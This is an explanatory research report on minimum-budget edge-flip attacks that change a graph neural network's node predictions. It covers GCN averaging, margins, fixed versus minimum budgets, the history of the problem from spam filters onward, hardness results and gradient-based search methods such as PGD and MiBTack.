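# Minimum-budget attacks on graph neural networks: finding the fewest edge changes that flip a node's prediction

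## Graph neural networks and attacks that change edges

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data about connected items, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that send one another money, or people who are friends. It computes a prediction for each item from that item's own description and the descriptions of the items connected to it. The connections usually make the predictions better, because connected items tend to be alike. But an attacker who adds or deletes a few connections can change the prediction for an item without changing the item's description.

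A minimum-budget attack searches for the fewest edge changes that flip a node's prediction. That number is often small. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) reran widely used attacks under common conditions, on a deliberate mix of easy and hard targets. On a standard citation network, the most successful attack made the model misclassify about 32% of targets with one edge change per target. The true share that one change could flip may be higher, because the attack may have missed some changes that work.

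GNNs are in wide commercial use. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes the system that ranks friend suggestions at the social network VK, on a graph of 194 million users and 28 billion friendships. In an online trial, it raised friend additions from recommendations by 16% over the existing system. VK's user profiles provide little useful information, so the model depends heavily on who knows whom. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on running GNNs over very large graphs, lists content recommendation at Pinterest, product recommendation at Alibaba and travel-time estimates in Google Maps. Fraud detection is closer to the problem that the attack literature studies, because the model has to classify individual users. *Grad* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests a fraud detector on data from the payment platform WeChat Pay, with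 users as nodes and transactions as edges.

### Nodes, edges and missing labels

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a citation network, each node is a paper, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that describes it. For a paper, these typically record which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in its text. A node's adjacency vector has one entry for every node in the graph, equal to 1 if an edge joins the two nodes and 0 otherwise. A node's degree is the number of edges it has.

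Node classification assigns each node in a graph to one of several classes, such as a paper's research topic, when only a few nodes are labelled. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) used 20 labelled papers per class. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers on seven topics, that makes 140 labels. Training uses the words and citations of all the papers, but only those 140 labels.

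A model can learn from so few labels because papers tend to cite papers on the same topic. Averaging over neighbours strengthens the evidence about each node when they share its class, but does harm when they do not. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, gives the example of fraudulent accounts that connect to legitimate ones for cover. Averaging then obscures the signal the model needs, and the model may do worse than a classifier that ignores the edges.

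### One layer of a graph convolutional network

The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling introduced in the same paper, remains a standard test model for attacks. It works in layers. Each layer replaces the vector h(v) that currently describes node v with a new one:

    h′(v) = ReLU( W · Σ h(u) / √( d(u) · d(v) ) )

The sum runs over v and all its neighbours u. The number d(u) is the degree of u plus one, because the model treats every node as its own neighbour. W is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In the first layer, h(u) is the feature vector of u. The last layer replaces ReLU with softmax, which turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to one.

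Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, point out that only the averaging separates a GCN from an ordinary neural network applied to each node alone. Edge changes act through this averaging, and the division by degrees determines how much each one matters. If a target has three neighbours, each of which also has three, every d is 4, and the target's own vector and those of its neighbours all enter the sum with weight 1/√(4·4) = 0.25. Suppose an attacker then connects the target to a node that had only one edge. The target's d rises to 5 and the new neighbour's to 3. The new neighbour gets weight 1/√(5·3) ≈ 0.26, which is more than the target's own vector, now at 0.20, or each old neighbour, now at about 0.22. If the attacker had instead picked a hub that ends up with 100 neighbours, the hub's weight would have been 1/√(5·101) ≈ 0.04.

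Adding an edge therefore brings in a new vector and reduces the weight of all the old ones. Ngo and colleagues report that targets with many neighbours are harder to attack, which may be because each edge contributes a smaller share of the sum.

Most of the GCNs in this literature have two layers. In the first, every node combines its own information with its neighbours'. In the second, the target averages over these updated neighbours, so its prediction depends on nodes up to two steps away. With K such layers, it depends on nodes up to K steps away. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, use this to shrink the problem, since changes to nodes beyond K steps have no effect on the target. The limit protects the target less when an attacker may add edges to it, because a new edge can connect it to any node in the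 graph and bring that node's neighbours within two steps.

Two variants of the GCN recur in the experiments. Simple Graph Convolution (SGC), from Wu and colleagues, removes the ReLU between layers, so the model averages the features in a fixed way and then applies one linear classifier. *Predict then Propagate* (Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018) introduced APPNP, which first predicts a class for each node from its own features and then spreads the predictions along the edges, mixing a fixed share of the node's own first prediction back in at every step. An attack that changes only edges does not affect that share.

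### Margins and edge flips

The margin measures how far a prediction is from being wrong. It is the model's score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) compute it from the output probabilities in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*. In their example of one node in Cora, the model assigns probability 0.857 to the correct topic and 0.055 to the runner-up, so the margin is 0.802. An attack succeeds once it pushes the margin below zero.

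Papers differ in which class they treat as correct. Zhang and colleagues use the true label. Liu and colleagues, who try to prove that no attack exists, use the model's original prediction, even if it was wrong. The two definitions agree for every node that the model classifies correctly before the attack. For a node that it misclassifies, the margin against the true label is negative before the attacker changes any edges.

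An edge flip adds an edge that is absent or deletes one that is present. To write a set of flips down, take the target's adjacency vector a and a second vector δ of the same length, with a 1 for every connection to flip and a 0 for every connection to leave alone. The new adjacency vector is

    a′ = a + (1 − 2a) ⊙ δ

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The factor 1 − 2a equals +1 where there is no edge and −1 where there is one, so it gives each flip the right direction. With four possible neighbours, for instance:

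| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (edges now) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| δ (flips) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 − 2a | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| a′ (edges after) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker has connected the target to node 2 and cut its edge to node 4. The size of the attack is the number of ones in δ, which is two here. An undirected edge appears in the adjacency vectors of both nodes it connects, but flipping it counts as one change.

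### What the attacker may do

A count of flips means little until it is clear when the attacker acts, what the attacker knows and which edges are within reach.

An evasion attack changes edges after training, so the model's weights stay fixed and only the graph it uses for prediction is altered. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so the attacker has to predict how the changes will affect the trained model. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, considered evasion unrealistic for node classification because the nodes to be classified are already part of the training graph, so a changed graph requires a retrained model. This is true of the benchmark procedure, but according to *ATLAS*, operators of deployed systems commonly retrain at intervals, such as daily or weekly, and the model has to keep answering requests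 in between. An attacker who changes edges between retrainings is therefore carrying out an evasion attack.

Ngo and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the labels. A gray-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, and trains a substitute model to plan the attack. A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor labels. Ngo and colleagues call full access "a strong but often unrealistic assumption", and they are right if the goal is to predict what a real attacker will manage. Zhang and colleagues assume full access anyway to study the worst case. The assumption is also justified when studying minimum budgets, because the smallest set of edge flips that changes a prediction depends on the model, the graph and the permitted edges, and the attacker's knowledge affects only whether they find it.

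The minimum can depend on which edges the attacker may change. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, whose edges and features the attacker can alter. In a direct attack, the target is an attacker node. In an influencer attack, the attacker makes changes at other nodes, which affect the target only through the averaging. For example, a fraudster might hijack several accounts to change the model's prediction for another. Allowing edits elsewhere as well as at the target can lower the minimum but never raise it. Two minimum budgets are therefore comparable only if both attackers could make the same kinds of flips.

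In the standard case used by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker acts at test time, has full knowledge of the model, and flips only edges connected to the target node. These conditions apply from here on unless stated otherwise.

Some people can make such changes. Zügner and colleagues mention fake friendships on social networks and manipulated reviews. Fraudsters on payment platforms already do this routinely. Yang and colleagues describe them building up ordinary transactions with honest users and committing fraud only rarely and at random times. By their measure, fraudsters on WeChat Pay were 83.2% similar to honest users, compared with 41.8% in an older dataset of Amazon users. These fraudsters choose their edges to avoid detection, though no one has reported them computing minimum edge sets.

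*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) argues that changing existing parts of a graph takes permissions an attacker seldom has and easily sets off alarms. This serious objection is strongest against deletions and edits between other people's nodes. It is weaker against additions at an account the attacker owns, because following or paying someone is ordinary use of the platform. These additions still vary in difficulty, since a payment needs only money, whereas an edge in VK's graph records a mutual friendship that the other person has to accept. A flip count treats all of these changes as equal. Zügner and colleagues doubted that limiting the count would keep an attack unnoticed, and also required the altered graph to keep nearly the same degree distribution as the original.

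### Four benchmark graphs

Most experiments on minimum budgets use four small public graphs. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation networks. Polblogs records links between political blogs around the 2004 US election; it has no node features, so a model can use only the links. The counts below come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Average degree |
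|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 4.1 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,325 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 16,724 | 2 | 27.4 |

These figures cover only the largest connected component of each graph, which is the largest set of nodes where every pair is linked by a path. Cora therefore has 2,485 nodes here but 2,708 in Kipf and Welling's paper. Counts differ slightly even between papers that reduce the graphs in the same way. For example, Zügner and colleagues count 3,757 edges in Citeseer and 16,714 in Polblogs. They also use Cora-ML, a different graph with 2,810 nodes, so two papers that report results on "Cora" may not be using the same data.

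Average degree matters more than graph size in the rest of this report. A typical paper in Citeseer has three or four edges, so deleting two removes at least half of them. On Polblogs, two flips amount to about 7% of an average blog's links.

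## Fixed budgets and minimum budgets

Fixed-budget and minimum-budget attacks work with the same two quantities, the margin and the number of flips. Each attack minimises one of them and puts a limit on the other. Write L(a′) for the target's margin after the attack, and ‖δ‖₀ for the number of flips in δ. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, slightly simplified, the fixed-budget problem for D flips is

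    minimise L(a′)   subject to   ‖δ‖₀ ≤ D

and the minimum-budget problem is

    minimise ‖δ‖₀   subject to   L(a′) < 0

Solving the fixed-budget problem shows how far D flips can lower the margin, even if the prediction doesn't change. Solving the minimum-budget problem gives the minimum budget b(v) for node v, which is zero if the model already misclassifies the node and infinite if no permitted set of flips changes the prediction.

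### Choosing the number in advance

A fixed-budget attack requires choosing the budget D in advance. The simplest rule is to use the same D for every node. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022), for example, allows two edge changes in one of its node-classification experiments. Another rule sets D to the target's degree, since nodes with many neighbours tend to be harder to attack. A third adds two to the degree, so that even a node with a single edge gets three edge changes. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) sets one budget for the whole graph and lets the attack divide it among the nodes.

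With any of these rules, D is only a guess at b(v), which differs from node to node. The attack fails if D is below b(v), even if one more flip would have worked, and it succeeds with unnecessary changes if D is above b(v). Zhang and colleagues call this a dilemma, because they want an attack to succeed and stay hard to notice.

The case against surplus flips assumes that fewer changes are harder to notice. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) constrains only the number of changed edges, and explains that unnoticeability is usually a proxy for the node's correct class staying the same. A later section discusses whether a small number of changes ensures this. The paper omits Zügner and colleagues' condition on the degree distribution because earlier experiments had shown that attacks could satisfy it with almost no loss of strength.

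Zhang and colleagues tested the degree rule on 250 target nodes in Cora, using a GCN as the model. They ran two existing attacks based on projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that follows gradients while staying within a budget, and set the budget for each target to its degree. Each attack used about 770 flips in total and still left 2 to 3% of the targets correctly classified. Their own minimum-budget attack, MiBTack, changed every prediction with 330 flips. Much of this gap follows from the set-up, since an attack designed to do the most damage with four flips isn't designed to stop at one, even if one is enough to change the prediction. Some of the failures may also come from the search rather than the budget, because a PGD attack can miss a successful set of flips that is within its budget.

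### A node that three additions flip

A small example shows both errors. Suppose a model averages the scores of a node and its neighbours, and predicts class A if the mean is positive and class B if it is negative. The mean then serves as the margin for a node whose correct class is A. The target and its four neighbours each score +1. The attacker can delete any of the target's edges and can connect the target to any of many nodes that score −2.

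| Nodes added | Sum of scores | Nodes in the mean | Mean | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | A |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.14 | A |
| 3 | −1 | 8 | −0.13 | B |
| 4 | −3 | 9 | −0.33 | B |
| 6 | −7 | 11 | −0.64 | B |

Adding three edges flips the prediction. An attacker with a budget of 2 fails and might conclude that the node is safe. A budget equal to the node's degree allows four edge changes, one more than needed. A budget of degree plus 2 allows six, three more than needed, although the extra changes push the mean much further below zero.

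The table covers only additions, so it does not prove that the minimum is three. The proof uses the sum of the scores, which always has the same sign as the mean because the mean is the sum divided by a positive number of nodes. Adding a node that scores −2 lowers the sum by 2, and deleting a neighbour that scores +1 lowers it by 1. These amounts do not depend on the attacker's other flips, so the most that k flips can lower the sum is the total of the k largest reductions. An attacker achieves this by always choosing the largest remaining reduction. Two flips lower the sum by at most 4, which leaves it at 1 or more, so the attack needs at least three flips and b(v) = 3 is the minimum.

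If the attacker can only delete edges, every remaining score is +1, so the mean stays at 1 even after the target has lost all its neighbours. The minimum budget under this rule is infinite. The same node under the same model can therefore have a minimum budget of three or be completely safe, depending on which flips the rules allow.

Taking the largest reductions first finds the smallest set of flips here because each flip changes the sum by a fixed amount. In a GCN, adding an edge also changes the weights of all the target's other edges, so the effect of each flip depends on the others, and this method is no longer guaranteed to find the smallest set.

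### Accuracy at every budget

The two problems are closely linked if a solver is perfect, meaning that it always finds the true optimum. Take N target nodes, and let A(D) be the model's accuracy on them when the attacker may spend up to D flips on each node separately. A node stays correctly classified at budget D exactly when no set of D or fewer flips changes its prediction, in other words when b(v) is greater than D. So

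    A(D) = (number of nodes with b(v) > D) / N

One list of minimum budgets therefore gives the accuracy at every D without running the attack again. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) give this as their reason for preferring minimum-norm attacks when evaluating image classifiers. A fixed-budget attack gives the accuracy at only one D per run. A perfect fixed-budget solver could still recover b(v) by trying D = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the best margin fell below zero.

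Take five nodes with minimum budgets of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4:

| Budget D | Nodes with b(v) > D | Accuracy A(D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |

The accuracy at D = 0 is the model's accuracy with no attack only if the margin uses the true label. If the margin uses the original prediction instead, no node has a minimum budget of zero and the curve starts at 100%.

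The sum of the minimum budgets also has a meaning on this curve. A node with b(v) = 4 counts as correct at D = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so it appears in four rows of the table. In general a node appears in b(v) rows. Adding up the rows therefore counts each node b(v) times:

    A(0) + A(1) + A(2) + … = (sum of all b(v)) / N

The left side is the area under the accuracy curve, drawn as steps of width one. In the example, the area is 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.6. Multiplying it by the number of targets gives 1.6 × 5 = 8, the sum of the five budgets. A total number of flips, such as the 330 that MiBTack needed on Cora, is therefore an estimate of this area times the number of targets.

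The formula doesn't work when some nodes have an infinite minimum budget, because accuracy never reaches zero and the area is infinite. The usual fix is to choose a cap C, end the sum at A(C − 1), and count every node that needs more than C flips as needing C. The two sides of the formula are then equal again, but the average depends partly on the choice of C.

### What an imperfect search does to the curve

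In practice, a search on a GNN can miss the smallest attack, so finding one with six flips shows only that b(v) is at most six. The found budget is never below the minimum budget, so a curve drawn from found budgets lies on or above the true one and makes the model look at least as robust as it is. If the search in the five-node example missed the two-flip attack on the fourth node and found one with three flips, the accuracy at D = 2 would appear to be 40% instead of 20%, and the total would be 9 instead of 8.

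The two kinds of search can also give inconsistent results. A fixed-budget search run at D = 5 may flip a node for which a minimum-budget search found no attack with fewer than six edge changes, or it may fail on a node that a minimum-budget search flipped with five or fewer. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the node's minimum budget, so it makes sense to keep the smallest attack that any search has found for each node. Only a proof that no smaller attack exists can show that this bound is the minimum.

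These errors have occurred in image classification. Pintor and colleagues list the accuracy under attack first claimed for defended models, alongside the lowest accuracy any evaluation had since found. For one leading model on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 59.5% for the same model and budget because later attacks were better. Pintor and colleagues also warn that many attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail together, so agreement between several searches is weaker evidence than it seems.

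### From spam filters to graphs

The search for the lowest-cost evasion is older than GNNs. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied a spammer who knows exactly how a naive Bayes filter works. Such a filter adds up evidence from the separate features of a message. Each change to the message has its own cost, and the spammer looks for the set of changes that gets it through at the lowest total cost, which Dalvi and colleagues called the "minimum cost camouflage". They showed that unequal costs make the problem at least as hard as the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem about packing items of different sizes and values. Making the most effective change first is then not always best. The spammer alters the message only if the camouflage costs less than the spammer gains by getting through, a decision that flip counts leave out.

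Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their spammer can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They defined the minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost of any message that the filter accepts. In their main experiments, each word added or disguised counted as one unit, as each edge flip does in a graph attack. Their algorithm starts from a legitimate message, which differs from the intended spam by many words. It then repeatedly drops one change, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. Lowd and Meek proved that for a filter that adds up word weights, the algorithm ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

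Lowd and Meek could also check how close their attack came to the true minimum. Anyone who knows the weights of such a filter can compute that minimum by taking the most useful changes first, for the same reason as in the mean-score example. In more than half of the runs that got started, the attack came within 17% of the minimum, and in the worst case it was 50% above. Most experiments on GNNs have lacked this comparison, because nobody can compute the true minimum directly from a GNN's weights. Lowd and Meek ended by asking whether their framework could extend to relational problems such as collective classification, in which a node's label depends on its neighbours' labels.

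Researchers working on images later named the two kinds of attack. A maximum-confidence attack makes the model as wrong as possible within a given limit on the change, and a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that makes it wrong. A norm is a measure of size. The one closest to a flip count is the ℓ₀ norm, which counts how many entries of the image change, regardless of how much each changes. MiBTack adapts the scheme of FMN, a minimum-norm attack by Pintor and colleagues, to graphs.

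### Was MiBTack the first?

Zhang and colleagues call their paper "the first study on a new minimum-budget topology attack". A topology attack changes a graph's edges. They also write that no minimum-norm attacks existed for discrete graph data. Several earlier papers are relevant to these claims.

Five years earlier, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) had already counted the edits needed per success in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*. Their attack, FGA, repeatedly changes the edge with the largest gradient. They reported the average number of modified links (AML) needed to make the model misclassify a target, and counted a target as 20 if 20 changes were not enough. On Cora with a GCN, changing only the target's own edges, FGA had an AML of 3.21, compared with 6.09 for Nettack (Zügner and colleagues) and 9.13 for DICE, which randomly chooses edges to delete and add, taking class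 into account. Chen and colleagues also plotted the success rate for every budget from 1 to 20. By the capped version of the identity above, the AML is the area over that success curve, so they had published both the accuracy curve and its summary.

The cap affects the averages Chen and colleagues report. Nettack succeeded on 92.87% of the Cora targets. The remaining 7.13% were counted as 20 changes each and contributed about 1.4 of the 6.09, so its successful attacks took about five changes on average. On Polblogs, random changes never succeeded, so their AML was exactly 20, which doesn't measure how many changes would have been enough. The AML figures are also not comparable with MiBTack's totals, because Chen and colleagues retrained the model after each attack. *Fast Gradient Attack* anticipated minimum-budget attacks by counting the changes each attack used, but it didn't minimise that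 number. FGA picks each edge for its immediate effect and never goes back to look for a smaller set.

*Time-aware Gradient Attack on Dynamic Network Link Prediction* (2019) uses the same measure, with a cap of 10, for attacks that hide a link from a model that predicts future links. Its definition refers to the number of links an attacker needs to modify "at least", which literally means the true minimum, but the experiments could report only what the search found.

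Others had stated the optimisation problem itself. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, studied the case that Lowd and Meek had left open. They minimised the total cost of the edge changes needed for all of the attacker's chosen nodes to escape detection. With one target, equal costs and no other limits, this is the minimum-budget problem. But they designed the attack for collective classification and for a group of targets at once, and when they tested the resulting edge changes on GCNs, Nettack did better. Xu and colleagues (2019) defined a topology attack as "finding minimum edge perturbations" that mislead a GNN, but then solved a fixed-budget problem.

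Two papers from 2021 come closer. *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks* (Mu, Wang et al., 2021) minimises the number of edge changes needed to change a GNN's prediction, with an upper limit on the share of edges changed, but the GNN classifies whole graphs, such as molecules, rather than single nodes. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve et al., 2021) searches for the fewest edge deletions that change a GNN's prediction for a single node. It presents the result as a counterfactual explanation, which explains a prediction by showing what would have had to be different. The search balances changing the prediction against the number of deleted edges, and keeps the smallest successful set it finds. On three artificial graphs, it succeeded for most nodes and deleted fewer than three edges on average.

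Deletion-only counterfactual explainers serve a different purpose, finding which edges the model relied on, but they solve the same mathematical problem with a narrower set of permitted edge flips. As the mean-score example shows, a node whose prediction would change after three edge additions may have no deletion-only explanation. According to *ATEX-CF* (2026), which combines attacks with explanations, most counterfactual methods for GNNs still rely on deletions, and additions help most where deletions fail. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) states the general problem as finding the graph closest to the original that receives a different prediction, which covers both additions and deletions.

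The claim that no minimum-norm attacks existed for graphs is therefore too broad, given Mu and colleagues' formulation. But MiBTack, unlike any of these earlier works, adjusts the budget for each node during the search to find the fewest edge additions and deletions that make a GNN misclassify that node. Zhang and colleagues then also treated the resulting number as a property of the node.

### When a fixed budget is the right choice

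Minimum budgets suit a tester who does not know how many edges an attacker can change, or who wants to know which nodes are fragile. Some other questions already specify a fixed budget.

A fixed budget is most clearly useful when the attacker's limits are known. Wang and Gong cap the number of changes per node because social networks often limit how many friends a user can have. If a platform allows a new account ten connections in its first week, its operator needs to know the model's accuracy against attacks with a budget of ten. Exact minimum budgets for all nodes would give this accuracy, but when the searches are imperfect, it may be better to use the computing time for attacks that make all ten changes.

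The known limit may be on total cost. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks* gives each edge a cost and limits both the total cost and the number of edges changed. On Citeseer, with a cost limit of 20, its attack did no better with six permitted edges than with four because it reached the cost limit first. Under Dalvi and colleagues' rule, if every flip costs the same and the attacker knows the value of a misclassification, the budget is the largest number of flips worth their cost.

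Fixed budgets also suit an attacker who has to spread one budget over many nodes, as in Xu and colleagues' version. Adding up the nodes' minimum budgets does not give the number of edge changes such an attack needs, because each b(v) is calculated with the rest of the graph unchanged. A single new edge between two targets might help to flip both, and an edge added to flip one target might make another harder to flip. Xu and colleagues also use a fixed budget to make a model more robust. They train it against the worst changes within that budget, so they have to set the budget before the attack can run.

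Flips beyond the minimum can be useful, because an attack that only just crosses the decision boundary can fail if the operator retrains the model or if the attacker's copy of the model is slightly wrong. When Zhang and colleagues retrained models on the changed graphs, they set MiBTack to aim for a more confident misclassification. With this setting, more attacks still worked after retraining, but the total number of flips rose.

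## Why the smallest set of edges is hard to find

In principle, a brute-force search can find the minimum budget by testing each edge flip alone, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on until a set changes the prediction. This also proves that the budget is the minimum, because the search has already ruled out every smaller set.

The smallest set of edges is hard to find because there are so many possible sets. A target in Cora can gain or lose an edge to any of the other 2,484 nodes. The times in the table assume a computer that can run the model on 10,000 changed graphs a second.

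| Flips in the set | Sets in Cora | Time for Cora | Sets in Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,484 | 0.25 seconds | 19,716 |
| 2 | 3.08 million | 5 minutes | 194 million |
| 3 | 2.55 billion | 3 days | 1.28 trillion |
| 4 | 1.58 trillion | 5 years | 6,290 trillion |

Brute force can check whether one or two flips are enough on a small graph, but it soon becomes impractical for larger sets of flips. Edge additions cause nearly all of the growth in the number of possible sets. A Cora node with four edges has only 16 possible sets of deletions, including the empty one. If the attacker may flip edges anywhere in Cora, there are 3.09 million possible flips and about 4.9 billion billion sets of three flips.

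### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

A cleverer method might not need to go through the sets, but probably no method is fast on every graph. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) proves that deciding whether an attack exists within a given budget is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, in this case by making the flips and running the model. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one.

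The proof converts subset-sum, an NP-complete problem, into an attack on a GNN. Subset-sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of positive whole numbers add up exactly to a given total. For the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 14 and the total 17, Lu and colleagues would connect the target node to four nodes with these numbers as features, and to a fifth node with the feature −17. Their two-layer GNN adds up the features of the target's neighbours and takes the absolute value of the sum. It changes its prediction only if the result is below 1/2, which for whole numbers means zero.

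With all five edges in place, the sum is 13. The attacker can delete up to four edges but cannot add any. Deleting the edges to 5 and 8 brings the sum to zero, because 3 + 14 = 17. No single deletion reaches zero. Deleting the edge to 14 comes closest, with a sum of −1, but no further deletions can then bring the sum to zero. Finding a successful attack therefore amounts to solving the subset-sum problem.

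This result concerns the worst case, and its hard cases differ from the usual experiments in two ways. First, the budget grows with the graph, since the attacker may delete all but one of the target's edges. With a fixed budget of three, the number of brute-force tests grows roughly with the cube of the number of nodes. Computer scientists do not count that as NP-hard, although 2.55 billion tests per node is too many in practice. Second, the hard cases need very large numbers, because subset-sum is easy when the numbers are small. Cora's features are only zeros and ones, but a trained GCN multiplies them by weights that can take any value, so having binary features does not make Cora easy. Exact solvers, which a later section covers, find proven minima for many real nodes.

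### How flips change one another's effects

In a GCN, unlike in the mean-score example, the effect of a flip depends on the attacker's other flips. When the earlier target with d = 4 gained a neighbour that had only one edge, the new neighbour's weight was about 0.26. Adding a second such neighbour raises the target's d to 6, so each new neighbour's weight becomes 1/√(6·3) ≈ 0.24. The weight of each old neighbour drops from 0.22 to 0.20, and that of the target's own vector from 0.20 to 0.17.

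With only one layer, the search would still be manageable. Dividing by √d(v) shrinks all neighbours' contributions in the same proportion, and the target's own share depends only on its final number of edges. A tester could therefore take the most damaging additions and deletions for each wrong class and each way of splitting the budget between the two.

This method doesn't work with a second layer. In the first layer, each neighbour's average includes the target, with a weight that depends on the target's degree. Adding an edge to the target therefore changes the vectors of all its neighbours before the target averages over them in the second layer. Two new neighbours may also be connected to each other or have other neighbours in common.

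ReLU can also hide the effect of flips that work only in combination. Suppose one entry of the target's first-layer vector is −3 before ReLU, and each of two flips would add 2. Either flip alone brings it to −1, so ReLU still outputs 0. Both together bring it to +1. A search that tests flips one at a time would find that neither affects this entry.

Such interactions can even reverse the effect of edge flips on the loss. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) sampled pairs of flips around each node of Cora-ML, using a two-layer GCN. For every node, they found several pairs in which each flip alone moved the loss one way but both together moved it the other way. Reversals therefore occur throughout the graph, but this experiment doesn't show how often a search would encounter one.

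### Replacing whole flips with fractions

Relaxation avoids checking the sets one by one by letting each entry of δ take any value between 0 and 1. An entry of 0.3 creates an edge of weight 0.3 where there was none, or lowers the weight of an existing edge from 1 to 0.7. A GCN can process the resulting weighted graph. An edge of weight w between nodes u and v has the coefficient w/√(d(u)·d(v)) in the averaging and adds w to the degree of each node. A single gradient calculation then estimates, for every possible flip, how a small increase in its entry of δ would change the loss.

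The PGD attack of Xu and colleagues repeats two steps. It first moves δ in the direction that lowers the loss, which can push entries outside the range from 0 to 1 or make their sum exceed the budget. It then projects δ to the nearest point where every entry is between 0 and 1 and the sum is within the budget. Sometimes this only requires clipping, which sets negative entries to 0 and entries above 1 to 1. If the sum is still too large, the attack subtracts the same number μ from every entry before clipping, and chooses μ so that the clipped entries add up to the budget.

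A larger μ never gives a larger sum, so the attack can find the right value by bisection. It tries the middle of the possible range, keeps the half that contains the answer, and repeats. Suppose the budget is 2 and the gradient step gives the entries 1.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1. Clipping alone leaves a sum of 2.7. The range for μ runs from −1.1, the smallest entry minus 1, to 1.3, the largest entry.

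| μ | Entries after subtracting μ and clipping | Sum | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 2.4 | raise μ |
| 0.70 | 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | lower μ |
| 0.40 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0 | 1.6 | lower μ |
| 0.25 | 1, 0.65, 0.35, 0, 0 | 2.0 | stop |

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the attack runs for 200 rounds and then turns the fractions back into whole flips. It treats each entry as a probability, draws 20 random sets of flips, discards those over budget, and keeps the most damaging of the rest. If the search ended with the last row of the table, every draw would include the first flip, 65% would include the second, and 35% the third. About 23% of draws would include all three and exceed the budget. Twenty draws would usually be enough to test both possible pairs. But if the search ended with 40 entries of 0.05 each, which also total 2, there would be 780 possible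 pairs, and 20 draws would miss nearly all of them.

Xu and colleagues tested PGD with one budget for the whole graph, equal to 5% of its edges. On Cora, it raised the share of misclassified nodes from 18.2% to 28.0%, compared with 25.2% for a greedy attack, which picks one flip at a time. But a greedy attack did better than PGD in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021). When 10% of the edges in Cora-ML were changed, a GCN's accuracy fell to 64.1% under the greedy attack and 66.2% under PGD. The two attacks used different losses, so the comparison isn't purely between search methods, but it doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' statement that gradient-based solvers are much better than greedy ones.

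### The limit on flips and the gap after rounding

The limit ‖δ‖₀ ≤ D is not convex, although Zhang and colleagues say it is. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. With two possible flips and a budget of one, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have one non-zero entry, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) has two, which exceeds the budget. Xu and colleagues limit the sum of the entries instead. That limit is convex, and the midpoint satisfies it. The two limits are the same for whole flips but differ for fractional ones, as in the last row of the table above, where three entries are non-zero on a budget of two.

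The mistake matters little in practice. It is easy to project onto a limit on non-zero entries by keeping the D largest entries, setting the rest to zero and clipping. MiBTack uses a variant of this projection. PGD is also not guaranteed to find the best attack under either limit, because a GNN's loss is not convex.

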